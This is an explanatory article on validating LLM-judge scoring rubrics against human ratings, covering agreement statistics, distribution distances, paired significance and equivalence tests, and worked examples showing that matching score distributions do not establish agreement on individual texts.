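# Validating an Automated Rubric for LLM-Generated Text by Comparing Its Score Distribution with Human Scores

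## Automated rubrics, human ratings and what validation means

An automated rubric is a set of written scoring criteria that a program, usually a large language model (LLM), applies to texts. The program gives each text a score for each dimension, which is a single quality such as fluency, accuracy or relevance. Developers use automated rubrics to grade text written by other language models, from news summaries to hospital letters, and they call the model that applies the criteria the LLM judge. Validating such a rubric means gathering evidence that its scores can replace scores from human raters. One common piece of evidence is that the score distributions match, meaning that the share of texts that get each score from the judge is similar to the share that get it from people.

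Teachers used rubrics long before language models existed. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes a rubric as a list of criteria with a description of each level of performance. Some rubrics give a single overall score, while an analytic rubric scores each criterion separately, so a developer can see which criteria the judge handles badly.

### One summary, two sets of scores

In an invented example, a local paper reports that the town council voted to close the swimming pool from March to September for repairs costing £1.2 million. A language model summarises the article: "The council will close the town pool from March to September. Repairs will cost £2.1 million, and residents are angry." A human rater and an LLM judge each read the article and the summary, then score the summary from 1 (worst) to 5 (best).

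| | Fluency | Accuracy | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rater | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| LLM judge | 5 | 4 | 4 |

The human noticed that the summary swaps two digits in the cost and adds angry residents who aren't in the article. The judge took off a point for the residents but missed the swapped digits. A developer could use either score for fluency and relevance, but relying on the judge for accuracy would probably let a bad summary through.

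An LLM judge's scores are useful mostly because human graders are slow and expensive. Anthropic's guide for developers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, describes human graders this way, but also treats them as the gold standard for quality. *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared the time physicians and LLM judges took to score summaries of patient records. A physician needed about 600 seconds per summary, while the best LLM judge needed 22 seconds and about 5 cents. At those rates, comparing ten versions of a summariser on 200 records each would take one physician about 330 hours. The judge would take about 12 hours and cost $100.

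In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) found an even larger gap. Their judges needed less than a thousandth of the time and money that nonexpert human graders did, and in several cases were at least as accurate. The human comparison was a small pilot, though, and they still urge developers to check a judge against domain experts before relying on it.

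### The validation routine

That check has become fairly standard. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that evaluators validate automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. This best-practice guide comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. In practice, validation has five steps.

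1. Draw a sample of the texts that the rubric will have to score. In *iRULER* (2026), a study of LLM feedback on writing, the researchers drew 96 of 192 essays at random, balanced across topics and experimental conditions.
2. Have people score the sample with the same written criteria. Two English tutors did this for the essays. Both scored the same 24, which showed how far they agreed with each other, and they split the other 72.
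3. Run the automated rubric on the same texts. The result is a double-scored sample: every text in it has a human score and a judge's score on each dimension.
4. Compare the two sets of scores.
5. Decide whether to use the rubric, revise it and test again, or keep the human raters.

Most of the trouble is in step 4, because "compare" can mean comparing average scores or measuring how well the two sets of scores correlate. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) reports both. The researchers had people and a judge score the first 100 outputs of a task, which was a convenient sample but not a random one. Factuality averaged 3.21 from the judge and 3.17 from the humans, and fluency averaged 4.34 from the judge and 4.39 from the humans. The correlation between the judge's scores and the human scores was 0.884 for factuality and 0.861 for fluency.

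Computing the correlations requires matching the automated and human scores for each text, while the averages can be computed without knowing which text each score belongs to.

### What a score distribution leaves out

The table below shows the difference using paired scores for 100 invented summaries that a human and a judge both scored for accuracy. Each cell counts the summaries with one combination of scores, so the 9 in the third row means that nine summaries got a 3 from the human and a 4 from the judge.

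| Human score | Judge: 1 | Judge: 2 | Judge: 3 | Judge: 4 | Judge: 5 | Human total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 15 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 16 | 9 | 1 | 30 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 21 | 7 | 35 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 10 | 15 |
| Judge total | 4 | 15 | 28 | 35 | 18 | 100 |

The right-hand column is the human score distribution and the bottom row is the judge's. The two are close, with shares that differ by at most three percentage points at any score. Statistics such as the total variation distance summarize this closeness in a single number. But the same totals can come from different cell values. Randomly shuffling the judge's hundred scores among the summaries would leave both distributions unchanged, but the share of summaries that get the same score from the humans and the judge would drop from 58% to an expected 26%. A score distribution doesn't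 record which text received which score, so comparing distributions can't recover that information.

Real data can come close to the shuffled case. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), people used language models for three tasks, and then a judge and three human raters scored samples of their submissions. The judge averaged 3.85 and the humans 3.52 on outputs from GPT models, and 3.56 and 3.40 on outputs from Claude models. Although these averages were fairly similar, the judge's scores correlated with the raters' mean at only 0.16 for building an acronym and 0.17 for writing an outreach message. The correlation was higher for image generation, at 0.58.

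The cells also show where two scorers disagree. *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2024) includes a table of this kind for 246 essays from the TOEFL English test, comparing GPT-4's scores with those of e-rater, an older scoring program from the testing company ETS. The totals show that GPT-4 gave mostly 3s and e-rater mostly 4s. The cells show that 22% of the essays got a 3 from GPT-4 and a 4 from e-rater, while 6% got the reverse. The two programs gave the same score to half the essays.

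### Measures of agreement

Researchers boil a paired table down to one number in several ways. The values in the last column come from the 100 summaries above.

| Measure | How to compute it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | Share of texts with identical scores (the diagonal of the table) | 58% |
| Mean absolute error (MAE) | Average distance between the two scores: (38 × 1 + 4 × 2) / 100 | 0.46 points |
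| Pearson correlation | Covariance of the two sets of scores, divided by the product of their standard deviations | 0.77 |
| Spearman rank correlation | Pearson correlation of the ranks, with tied texts sharing an average rank | 0.74 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) | 1 − (observed mean squared difference) / (the same under random pairing) = 1 − 0.54 / 2.296 | 0.76 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance), with chance based on all raters' scores pooled; here disagreement is the squared difference | 0.77 |
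| Intraclass correlation (ICC) | Variance between texts / (variance between texts + remaining variance) | 0.77 or 0.87 |

All of these measures need paired scores, including QWK and alpha. Their chance terms depend only on the totals for each score, but their observed differences must be calculated from the cells, which count how often each pair of scores occurs.

They do not all measure the same thing, however. The two correlations measure tracking, that is, whether the judge gives higher scores to the texts that people score higher. If the scale had room and every one of the judge's scores rose by a full point, neither correlation would change, even though the judge would now be a point too generous throughout. Exact agreement and MAE would reflect the shift. Papers often print a p-value beside a correlation, but even a tiny p-value only rules out a correlation of zero.

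Exact agreement is a harsh measure on a five-point scale because it counts a near miss the same as a complete miss. Rao and Callison-Burch tested a judge on 100 chatbot conversations. On the criteria with ordered levels, exact agreement was only 38% to 58%, but 85% to 93% of the scores were within one step. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), a judge matched the combined label of five experts on 66.7% of 135 examples and came within one level on 98.5%. The quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) was 0.84, because QWK squares differences and so penalises small ones lightly.

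MAE is measured in scale points, so it is easy to compare with the typical human error. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for summaries of German clinical reports. The human benchmark over all criteria was 0.53 points. On succinctness, every LLM judge tested was off by more than a point on average.

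Krippendorff's alpha can be computed with any number of raters and with missing scores, so it can be used even when not every expert reads every text. ICC needs more care because it is a family of statistics. Its forms differ in whether they ignore a constant offset between raters, and in whether they describe the reliability of a single score or of an average over the raters. In the table above, the single-score form gives 0.77 and the average form 0.87 for the same hundred pairs.

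The choice of ICC form can change how reliable a judge appears. Croxford and colleagues reported an ICC of 0.818 for their best judge and a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.677. Social scientists commonly rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.8, so the judge looks strong by its ICC but barely passable by its alpha. The ICC was an average form that ignores constant offsets. With one set of human scores and one set from the judge, an average-form value of 0.818 corresponds to a single-score value of about 0.69, so most of the gap probably comes from the choice of form. An offset may explain some of the rest, since the judge's scores typically equalled the human ones or exceeded them by a point.

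### Human scores as the reference

Every measure in the table sensibly uses the human score as the standard, but human scores contain errors too. The agreement between human raters therefore limits how much agreement one can reasonably ask of a judge. Casabianca and colleagues compared pairs of trained human raters on three standardised tests and found a correlation of 0.94 on the Praxis writing test but only 0.70 on TOEFL. A judge that correlated at 0.70 with a human would do as well as a second human rater on TOEFL but much worse than one on Praxis. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* reports QWK from 0.74 to 0.90 between pairs of its five experts, on the same scale where the judge reached 0.84.

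Many studies therefore average several raters' scores or take their median. This reduces rater error, but it also narrows the distribution of human scores to which the rubric is compared. Suppose each rater's score is the text's underlying quality, with a variance of 0.8, plus an independent error with a variance of 0.4. One rater's scores then have a variance of 1.2. Averaging three raters reduces the error variance to 0.13 and the total to 0.93.

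The panel's scores correlate with underlying quality at 0.93, against 0.82 for a single rater, so a judge that tracks quality will usually correlate better with the panel than with any one of its members. The panel's scores are also less spread out, with fewer 1s and 5s. A judge whose scores were spread exactly like an individual rater's would therefore look too spread out beside the panel, even though nothing was wrong with it. Croxford and colleagues treated both sides alike by comparing the median of seven physicians' scores with the median of seven runs of the judge.

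### The evidence that assessment researchers ask for

Exam designers have worried about scoring for much longer than AI developers have, and they require much more than agreement. Casabianca and colleagues first say that human raters need training, a qualifying test and monitoring before their scores can serve as a reference. They then set out the following kinds of evidence for scoring by generative AI, condensed here.

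| Kind of evidence | What to collect |
|---|---|
| Internal structure | Reasons for the choice of model and prompt; agreement with human ratings, at the start and during use; tests of whether the model repeats its own scores over time |
| Response processes | Expert review of scored texts at every score level, of the model's stated reasons, and of odd cases such as off-topic texts or texts with instructions aimed at the judge |
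| Relations to external variables | Correlations with other tests and measures, next to the same correlations for human scores |
| Test content | Expert annotations at every score level; correlations between items |
| Consequences of use | Intended and unintended effects of relying on the scores |
| Fairness | Differences between human and machine scores within each group of test takers |

The list is longer than the one for older scoring programs, for reasons that also apply to automated rubrics. Engineers built programs like e-rater to predict human ratings, so the programs had some link to human judgment from the start. A prompted LLM has no such link unless someone fine-tunes it on human scores. It can also give the same text different scores on different runs. In their tests with the randomness setting at zero, a fine-tuned Llama model gave perfectly consistent scores, but GPT-4 did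 not.

For generated text, the groups in the last row are often the models that wrote it. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, the judge's scores followed the human raters' scores more closely on Claude's outputs than on GPT's.

Casabianca and colleagues also filled in their own list for GPT-4, using 1,581 responses from three tests. QWK with human ratings was 0.76, 0.67 and 0.55, lower than e-rater's each time. Content experts found the model's stated reasons accurate for 65% of the responses they reviewed. Several rows stayed partly or wholly empty because nobody had repeated the scoring at a later date or analysed odd responses, and the samples were too small to compare groups. They concluded that the evidence was too weak to use GPT-4's scores on high-stakes tests without e-rater or a human rater.

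## How a comparison of score distributions is carried out

The quickest way to compare two score distributions is to draw them on one chart. The developer counts how many texts got each score from the human raters and from the judge, converts the counts to shares, and overlays the two sets of bars. Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, drew charts like this for 33 judge configurations, each a language model with a particular prompt or training. The judges rated AI answers to workplace tasks on a nine-point scale. The human scores were 4,501 ratings from people with experience in the relevant occupations. Each chart shows the judge's scores as bars, with the human distribution outlined over them, and no configuration reproduced the human distribution.

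Bar charts suit whole-number scores. Some developers instead draw density curves, which are smoothed histograms. These work for fractional scores, but on a whole-number five-point scale the curve shows some texts scoring 3.5, which no rater gave, and often extends past 5.

### Means and spreads

After charting the scores, the evaluator compares their means and standard deviations (SDs), which measure spread. For the 100 invented summaries in the previous section, the human scores average 3.40 and the judge's 3.48, and both have an SD of 1.07. Lyu and Thompson report the difference in means, which they call bias, and the judge's SD divided by the workers'.

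Comparing only the means can miss a lot about how scores are distributed, especially in a small sample. Barbaric, Benseler and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-based decision aid for collaborative decision-making in juvenile idiopathic arthritis*, tested a program that suggests treatments for childhood arthritis. Three rheumatologists and a GPT-5 judge scored its output for ten cases on a scale from 1 (unacceptable) to 3 (excellent).

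| | Safety | Factual consistency | Treatment appropriateness | Acknowledging the patient's preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rheumatologists' mean | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Judge's mean | 2.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.8 |

The judge's mean safety score was close to the rheumatologists', but its scores on individual cases differed from theirs. Its mean was 0.2 above theirs and within the range of their individual means, 2.1 to 2.8. The published figures imply that its ten safety scores were two 1s, one 2 and seven 3s. It rated two outputs unacceptable for incomplete details on dosing and monitoring, while all three rheumatologists accepted both. It scored the other cases higher than most of the rheumatologists did, so the differences nearly cancelled in the mean. The study's case-by-case charts show these differences, but its table of means doesn't.

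### Four distances

A distance summarizes the whole chart in one number. The table below shows the steps for the 100 summaries. The cumulative share at a score is the share of texts with that score or lower.

| Score | Human share | Judge share | Difference | Human cumulative | Judge cumulative | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4% | 1 | 5% | 4% | 1 |
| 2 | 15% | 15% | 0 | 20% | 19% | 1 |
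| 3 | 30% | 28% | 2 | 50% | 47% | 3 |
| 4 | 35% | 35% | 0 | 85% | 82% | 3 |
| 5 | 15% | 18% | 3 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences, (1 + 0 + 2 + 0 + 3) / 2 = 3 percentage points, or 0.03. It equals the smallest share of scores that would have to change to turn one distribution into the other, and it ranges from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no scores in common).

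The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between the cumulative shares, which here is also 0.03.

The Wasserstein distance is the sum of the gaps, 1 + 1 + 3 + 3 = 8, or 0.08 scale points. It is the smallest average distance that scores must move to turn one distribution into the other. Here it equals the difference in means because scores only move up, but it is larger when some scores must move up and others down. *AcuityBench* (2026), a test of how well models judge the urgency of medical cases, uses the same formula for its four ordered levels.

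Jensen-Shannon divergence comes from information theory. Call the two distributions P and Q, and let M be their average, score by score. Then

JSD = ½ Σ p log(p/m) + ½ Σ q log(q/m),

where p, q and m are the shares at each score and a share of zero adds nothing. Each sum is a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. Some researchers use KL divergence directly between judge and human scores, but it changes when the two distributions trade places, and it becomes infinite if the second one has no texts at a score that the first one uses. Averaging the two distributions first removes both problems.

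Papers compute the Jensen-Shannon measure in different ways. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) uses base-2 logarithms, which keep the divergence between 0 and 1. *Human-Residual Steering* (2026) uses natural logarithms and takes the square root. For the 100 summaries, the first convention gives 0.0016 and the second gives 0.034, so a value is hard to interpret unless the paper states its formula.

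Total variation and Jensen-Shannon also ignore the order of the scores. Suppose a judge's distribution matches the human one except that 10% of the texts move from 5 to another score. The total variation distance is 0.10 whether they move to 4 or to 1. The Wasserstein distance is 0.10 points if they move to 4 and 0.40 if they move to 1, which suits a rating scale much better. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses Wasserstein partly because it reflects both a shift and a change of shape, though it applies the distance to statistical estimates of each text's quality rather than to raw scores.

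### How small is small enough

None of these distances has a natural threshold for calling two distributions similar. *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (2025) points out that a Wasserstein or KL value can't show similarity without a baseline, and that the choice of baseline can determine the conclusion.

The distance between two groups of humans is the obvious reference point for judging the distance between models and humans. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) compared the labels that models and people gave to political speech. The total variation distance was 0.49 between a group of models and the humans, 0.45 between one set of humans and another, and 0.75 for a randomised baseline, so the models were nearly as close to people as people were to each other. *The threat of analytic flexibility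 in using large language models* (2025) used language models to imitate survey respondents and split the real respondents into two halves. On one questionnaire, the halves were 0.05 apart in Wasserstein distance, while the models averaged 0.19 from the humans, nearly four times as far.

Neither study scored text quality, but the method also applies to it. The best baseline for an automated rubric is probably a second human rater scoring the same texts. Using different texts would add sampling error. Even if the same person scored them all, two random samples of 100 texts from the human distribution above would typically differ by about 0.1 in total variation.

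### What each kind of mismatch reveals

The next table compares the human score distribution with those of the judge from the worked example and four more invented judges, each with a different fault. The Jensen-Shannon column uses base-2 logarithms and does not take the square root.

| | Share of scores 1 / 2 / 3 / 4 / 5 (%) | Mean | SD | Total variation | Jensen-Shannon | Wasserstein | Kolmogorov-Smirnov |
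|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 5 / 15 / 30 / 35 / 15 | 3.40 | 1.07 | – | – | – | – |
| Close match | 4 / 15 / 28 / 35 / 18 | 3.48 | 1.07 | 0.03 | 0.002 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Harsh | 20 / 30 / 35 / 15 / 0 | 2.45 | 0.97 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| Narrow | 0 / 10 / 40 / 50 / 0 | 3.40 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Bunched | 0 / 30 / 5 / 60 / 5 | 3.40 | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
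| Ceiling | 0 / 5 / 10 / 25 / 60 | 4.40 | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.45 |

No single column shows every difference between the judges' scores and the human scores. The narrow and bunched judges have the same mean as the humans. The bunched judge's SD is also close to the human SD, even though it hardly ever gives a 3. The harsh and bunched judges are equally far from the humans on the Jensen-Shannon measure, but matching the human distribution would take more than twice as much movement of scores for the harsh judge.

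A constant shift suggests that the judge applies the criteria more strictly or more generously than people do. In Lyu and Thompson's audit, 29 of the 33 configurations scored the answers lower on average than the workers did, and the other four scored them higher. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the lowest scores, averaging 3.23 points below the workers on the nine-point scale, and it scored 86% of the answers lower than the worker did. On the workers' scale, a score of 7 or more meant that an answer was usable without edits. The workers gave 61.1% of the answers such a score, while Opus gave one to 3.0%.

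A narrow spread means that the judge rarely gives scores near the ends of the scale. Jordan, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *MAGIC*, built an essay-scoring system in which five language-model agents each score one trait, such as organisation or grammar, and another model combines their work into an overall score. They tested it on 48 practice essays for the GRE, an American graduate admissions exam, with scores from 0 to 6. The agents' trait scores clustered near the middle, while the human scores covered the full range. Even so, when the system ran on the small model Gemma 3 12B, its overall scores reached a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of 0.813 against the published human scores.

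The QWK is for the overall score, whereas the clustering is in the trait scores. The research team itself assigned the human trait scores. The essays came from test-preparation material, whose examples are usually chosen to illustrate each score level, so the human range was probably wider than in an ordinary batch of essays.

A sample with plenty of very good and very bad work is useful for spotting a judge that avoids the ends of the scale, because the judge will give visibly fewer extreme scores than the human raters did. Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, ran such a test on clock drawings, which doctors use to screen for cognitive impairment. Their 597 drawings included about 100 at each score from 0 to 5. All the language models gave too few 0s and 5s and too many 1s and 4s, yet GPT-5 was within one point of the human score on 92% of the drawings.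 Adding 30 scored examples to the prompt, five at each level, didn't remove the effect. The models' score distributions would have looked much closer to the human one if most of the drawings had been 2s and 3s.

Bunching happens when a judge gives a few scores too often. *PRAIB* (2026) compared language models' ratings of scientific papers with those of human reviewers on a ten-point scale. A Qwen model gave 8s 33.1 percentage points more often than the humans did, and gave too few 3s, 5s and 6s. A DeepSeek model's ratings were concentrated on 2 and 8. GPT-5 came closest to the human distribution. The extreme case in Lyu and Thompson's audit was Llama-3.3-70B, which gave nearly every answer an 8. Its mean was only 0.91 points above the workers' mean, a smaller gap than most of the other judges had, but a judge that gives every answer the same score can't distinguish good answers from bad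 ones.

A judge has a ceiling problem when it gives so many top scores that it can't separate good texts from excellent ones. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), language models scored solutions to research-level maths problems from 1 to 10. Scores from two Qwen judges clustered near 10, especially those from the larger one, while two GPT-OSS judges spread their scores for the same solutions across the scale.

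That comparison works because the judges scored the same solutions. A single judge's histogram is ambiguous, since high or tightly packed scores may reflect the texts rather than the judge. In *A Multi-Task Evaluation of LLMs' Processing of Academic Text Input* (Li, Qin and Liu Sheng, 2025), Gemini rated 246 journal articles from 1 to 10. The scores averaged 8.3 with an SD of 0.50, and none fell below 6.0. Gemini may use a narrow range of scores, but all the articles came from leading journals, so careful human readers might also have given most of them an 8.

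Small differences between two score distributions can produce a large difference in the share of texts above a cut-off. GPT-OSS-120B, scoring one answer at a time, had the smallest bias in Lyu and Thompson's audit, at +0.12 points. Its SD was 83% of the workers', so more of its scores were close to the cut-off of 7. It accepted 78.4% of the answers, 17.3 percentage points more than the workers did. Lyu and Thompson therefore recommend reporting the full distribution and the share of texts above several cut-offs, along with the bias and the SD ratio.

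### The grading scale and the way of reading a score

The same judge model can produce quite different score distributions depending on the scale, the prompt and how a program extracts the score.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six language models score 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The intraclass correlation (ICC) between the students' average and the models' average was 0.853, 0.805 and 0.840 respectively. For summaries alone, the ICC was much lower, at 0.582, 0.463 and 0.567.

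They also converted all scores to a range of 0 to 1 and checked whether each model's scores agreed across scales. If a judge only stretched its scores to fit the scale, the ICC across scales would be 1. It averaged 0.949 for rating toxicity but only 0.740 for answers to open-ended questions, and it was 0.479 for the small model Mistral-7B. Some of the drop may be random variation between runs, because the models ran at a setting that allows it. Even so, a developer who validates a rubric on a 0–5 scale shouldn't assume that the result holds on 0–100. Liu, James and colleagues (2026) found in *JudgeMoE* that the preferable range varied with the judge and the dataset, so 0–5 isn't always the best choice.

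The prompt can matter even more. Lyu and Thompson tried one fine-tuned Qwen model with two prompts. With a prompt that showed one answer at a time, it gave scores 1.21 points higher than the workers' and accepted about 90% of the answers. With a prompt that showed about five answers together and included scored examples, it gave scores 0.65 points lower than the workers' and accepted 51%.

The program must then turn the model's output into a score. Before a language model writes a score, it assigns a probability to each possible one. Most programs use the score the model writes, which is usually the most likely one. A program can instead average all the possible scores, weighting each by its probability. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) illustrates the difference with two short stories. The most likely score for both is 5, the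 top of the scale, but the weighted averages are 3.84 and 3.31, so the two methods would place the stories at different points in the score distribution.

The weighted average keeps distinctions that are lost when only the most likely score is used. When Wang and colleagues scored pairs of answers on a nine-point scale, the most likely score produced ties in 17% of pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. The weighted average picked the better answer more accurately than the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons. Asking the model to explain its reasoning before scoring reduced this benefit, because the probabilities then concentrated on fewer scores. For GPT-4o, the average SD of those probabilities fell from 0.103 to 0.039 of the scale's length.

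A weighted average may be a better score, but it can make the distributions harder to compare. Human raters usually give whole numbers, which a judge's scores of 3.84 or 3.31 will almost never match exactly, so the developer has to round the judge's scores or group both sets into the same bands before computing total variation.

### Single scores against averaged scores

Averaging human scores causes a similar problem, because a panel's average scores are less spread out than one rater's. In the previous section's example, one rater's scores have an SD of 1.10, and the average scores of 12 such raters would have an SD of 0.91. A judge whose scores matched the panel's spread would look fine on the chart, even though its scores would be less spread out than a typical human rater's.

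To avoid this, the developer can compare the judge with one rater at a time, or pool the individual human scores into one distribution without averaging them. Averaging several runs of the judge only partly solves the problem. Scores from repeated runs of one model usually vary less than scores from different people, so averaging seven runs narrows the judge's distribution less than averaging seven raters narrows the human one.

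### Significance tests for paired scores

Developers often add a significance test to the chart. The usual two-sample tests are the t-test for means, Levene's test for spreads and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test for whole distributions. All three assume that the two sets of scores are independent, but researchers sometimes apply them to sets that are not. For example, Li, Qin and Liu Sheng used Levene's test and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to compare human scores for generated abstracts with human scores for generated critiques, although the same 87 people had supplied both sets.

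A double-scored sample breaks the assumption of independence too, because both sets of scores come from the same texts. A clear, accurate summary tends to get a high score from both the human and the judge, so the two distributions rise and fall together from sample to sample. A test for independent samples therefore overestimates how much the distributions differ by chance, and misses real differences. For the 100 summaries, the standard error of the difference in means is 0.073 when calculated from the pairs but 0.15 when the scores are treated as independent. If the judge scored 0.2 points too high on average, the difference would be 2.7 standard errors in the paired calculation but only 1.3 in the other. This mistake favours the rubric, because a developer who misses the difference will probably report a match.

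Two standard tests take the pairing into account.

| Test | What it tests | Result for the 100 summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Stuart-Maxwell | Whether the human and the judge use each score equally often | Chi-squared = 1.42 with 4 degrees of freedom, p = 0.84 |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank | Whether the judge's scores tend to be higher or lower than the human scores for the same texts | 25 texts higher, 17 lower, p = 0.28 |

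The Stuart-Maxwell test compares the differences between the human and judge totals for each score, here 1, 0, 2, 0 and −3 texts, with the number of texts on which the two scorers disagreed. It can detect a shift, a narrow spread or bunching, but it ignores the order of the scores and is unreliable when few texts get a particular score.

The Wilcoxon test drops the 58 texts with identical scores and ranks the other 42 differences by absolute size. It then compares the sum of the ranks for upward differences (529.5) with the sum for downward ones (373.5). The test is therefore good at detecting harsh or lenient judges, but it can easily miss a judge that scores in too narrow a range, raising low scores and lowering high ones by similar amounts.

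A developer who prefers one of the distances can check whether it is statistically significant with a permutation test. A program goes through all the texts, randomly swapping the human and judge scores for some of them, and then recalculates the distance. It repeats this a few thousand times. The p-value is the share of the recalculated distances that are at least as large as the original one.

### Why a non-significant result does not show a match

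Even the right test can't prove that two distributions are the same. A p-value above 0.05 means only that the sample didn't provide strong evidence of a difference, and small samples rarely provide it.

The result of a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test depends heavily on sample size. With n texts in each group, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions must exceed roughly 1.36 × √(2/n) to be significant at the 5% level. That threshold is about 0.27 for 50 texts per group and about 0.06 for 1,000. The narrow and bunched judges above both have a gap of 0.15, so they would pass with 50 texts, and even with 100, where the threshold is 0.19, although one never gives a 1 or a 5 and the other hardly uses the middle of the scale. These thresholds assume continuous scores and independent samples. With five possible scores and paired texts, the test is even less likely to detect a difference.

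A very large sample can make a gap statistically significant even if the gap is too small to affect any decision. This may be true of a gap of 0.07, which is significant with 1,000 texts.

### Equivalence testing

For an equivalence test, the developer first chooses a margin, which is the largest difference that wouldn't matter in practice. Unlike an ordinary significance test, which assumes that there is no difference, an equivalence test assumes that the true difference is at least as large as the margin. The developer can claim equivalence only if the data provide enough evidence to reject this assumption.

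For means, the usual method is two one-sided tests. One checks that the judge's mean score is not above the human mean by the margin or more, and the other checks that it is not below by that much. At the 5% level, the judge passes if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin. For the 100 summaries, the difference is 0.08 points and the interval runs from −0.04 to 0.20, so the means count as equivalent with a margin of 0.25 points. With only 25 texts and the same difference and spread, the interval would run from −0.17 to 0.33 and the judge would fail. An ordinary significance test would find no significant difference in either sample.

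The developer has to fix the margin before seeing the scores. With a margin of 0.15, the comparison on the 100 summaries would fail, so anyone who chose the margin afterwards could get either result. A sensible margin depends on how the scores will be used. If a team releases a new summariser only when its average score improves by 0.3 points, a judge whose bias could plausibly reach 0.25 would be too imprecise. The gap between two trained human raters is another reasonable guide.

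Scores can have equivalent means but different distributions. The bunched judge has exactly the human mean, so given enough texts it would pass an equivalence test of means with any margin. To test the whole shape, the developer can set a margin for the Wasserstein distance and use the bootstrap. This draws new samples from the existing texts with replacement, keeping each text's human and judge scores together. The judge passes if at least 95% of the resampled distances fall below the margin. Resampling tends to inflate small distances, so this test is somewhat strict, and even a judge that is truly close to the humans may need several hundred texts to pass.

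## Why matching distributions do not establish agreement

A developer who finds that two score distributions match usually wants to conclude something about individual texts. Written out in full, the reasoning is:

1. The judge's score distribution matches the human one.
2. If two score distributions match, the judge and the human raters have judged the texts in much the same way.
3. So the automated rubric tracks human judgment.

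Distances and significance tests can support the first premise. They can't support the second, which is false.

Researchers rarely state the second premise outright, but some name their measures as if it were true. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* uses the term "human alignment" for the Wasserstein distance between its quality estimates from the judge's scores and those from human scores. It treats a small distance as a sign that the judge's overall perception of quality aligns with people's, even when the judge's estimates cover a wider or narrower range. The distance isn't the only evidence, because a judge must pass a round of checks first. But the distance would not change if the judge's estimates for the best and worst texts were swapped.

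### Three judges with one score distribution

Suppose human raters score 100 texts. They give 10 texts a score of 1, 20 texts a 2, 40 texts a 3, 20 texts a 4 and 10 texts a 5. Three judges then score the same texts, and all three produce this same distribution. The first judge gives every text its human score. The second assigns the same 100 scores at random. The third reverses the scale, so a text with a human score of 5 gets a 1 and a text with a 4 gets a 2.

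| | Identical scores | Shuffled scores (expected values) | Reversed scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 100% | 26% | 40% |
| MAE | 0 | 1.2 points | 1.6 points |
| Correlation | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| QWK | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Total variation, Jensen-Shannon, Wasserstein and Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The shuffled judge matches the human score on 26% of texts on average. Each text's chance of a match equals the share of texts with its score, so a text that humans scored 3 has a 40% chance of being assigned a 3, and the overall rate is 0.1² + 0.2² + 0.4² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.26. The reversed judge has a higher exact agreement of 40%, because reversing the scale leaves the 40 scores of 3 unchanged. It is two points off on 40 other texts and four points off on the last 20, so its MAE is (40 × 2 + 20 × 4) / 100 = 1.6.

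Like the distances, the significance tests fail to detect the disagreement. The Stuart-Maxwell test compares the total number of texts at each score, and these totals are equal. The reversed judge scored 30 texts too high and 30 too low by the same amounts, so the Wilcoxon test gives p = 1. The Wilcoxon test would almost never find a significant difference for the shuffled judge either.

An equivalence test of the means also passes the reversed judge if the sample is large enough. With 100 texts and a margin of 0.25 points, the judge fails because the paired differences are so large that the 90% confidence interval for their mean runs from −0.37 to 0.37. With 400 texts in the same proportions, the interval shrinks to about ±0.18 and the judge passes, although it still gives the best texts the worst scores.

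These differences matter when someone acts on the scores. Suppose the developer discards every text that the judge scored 1 or 2. With any of the three judges, the developer discards 30 texts. With the first judge, they are the same 30 that the human raters scored 1 or 2. With the second, only about nine of them are, and with the third, they are the 30 texts that the human raters scored 4 or 5.

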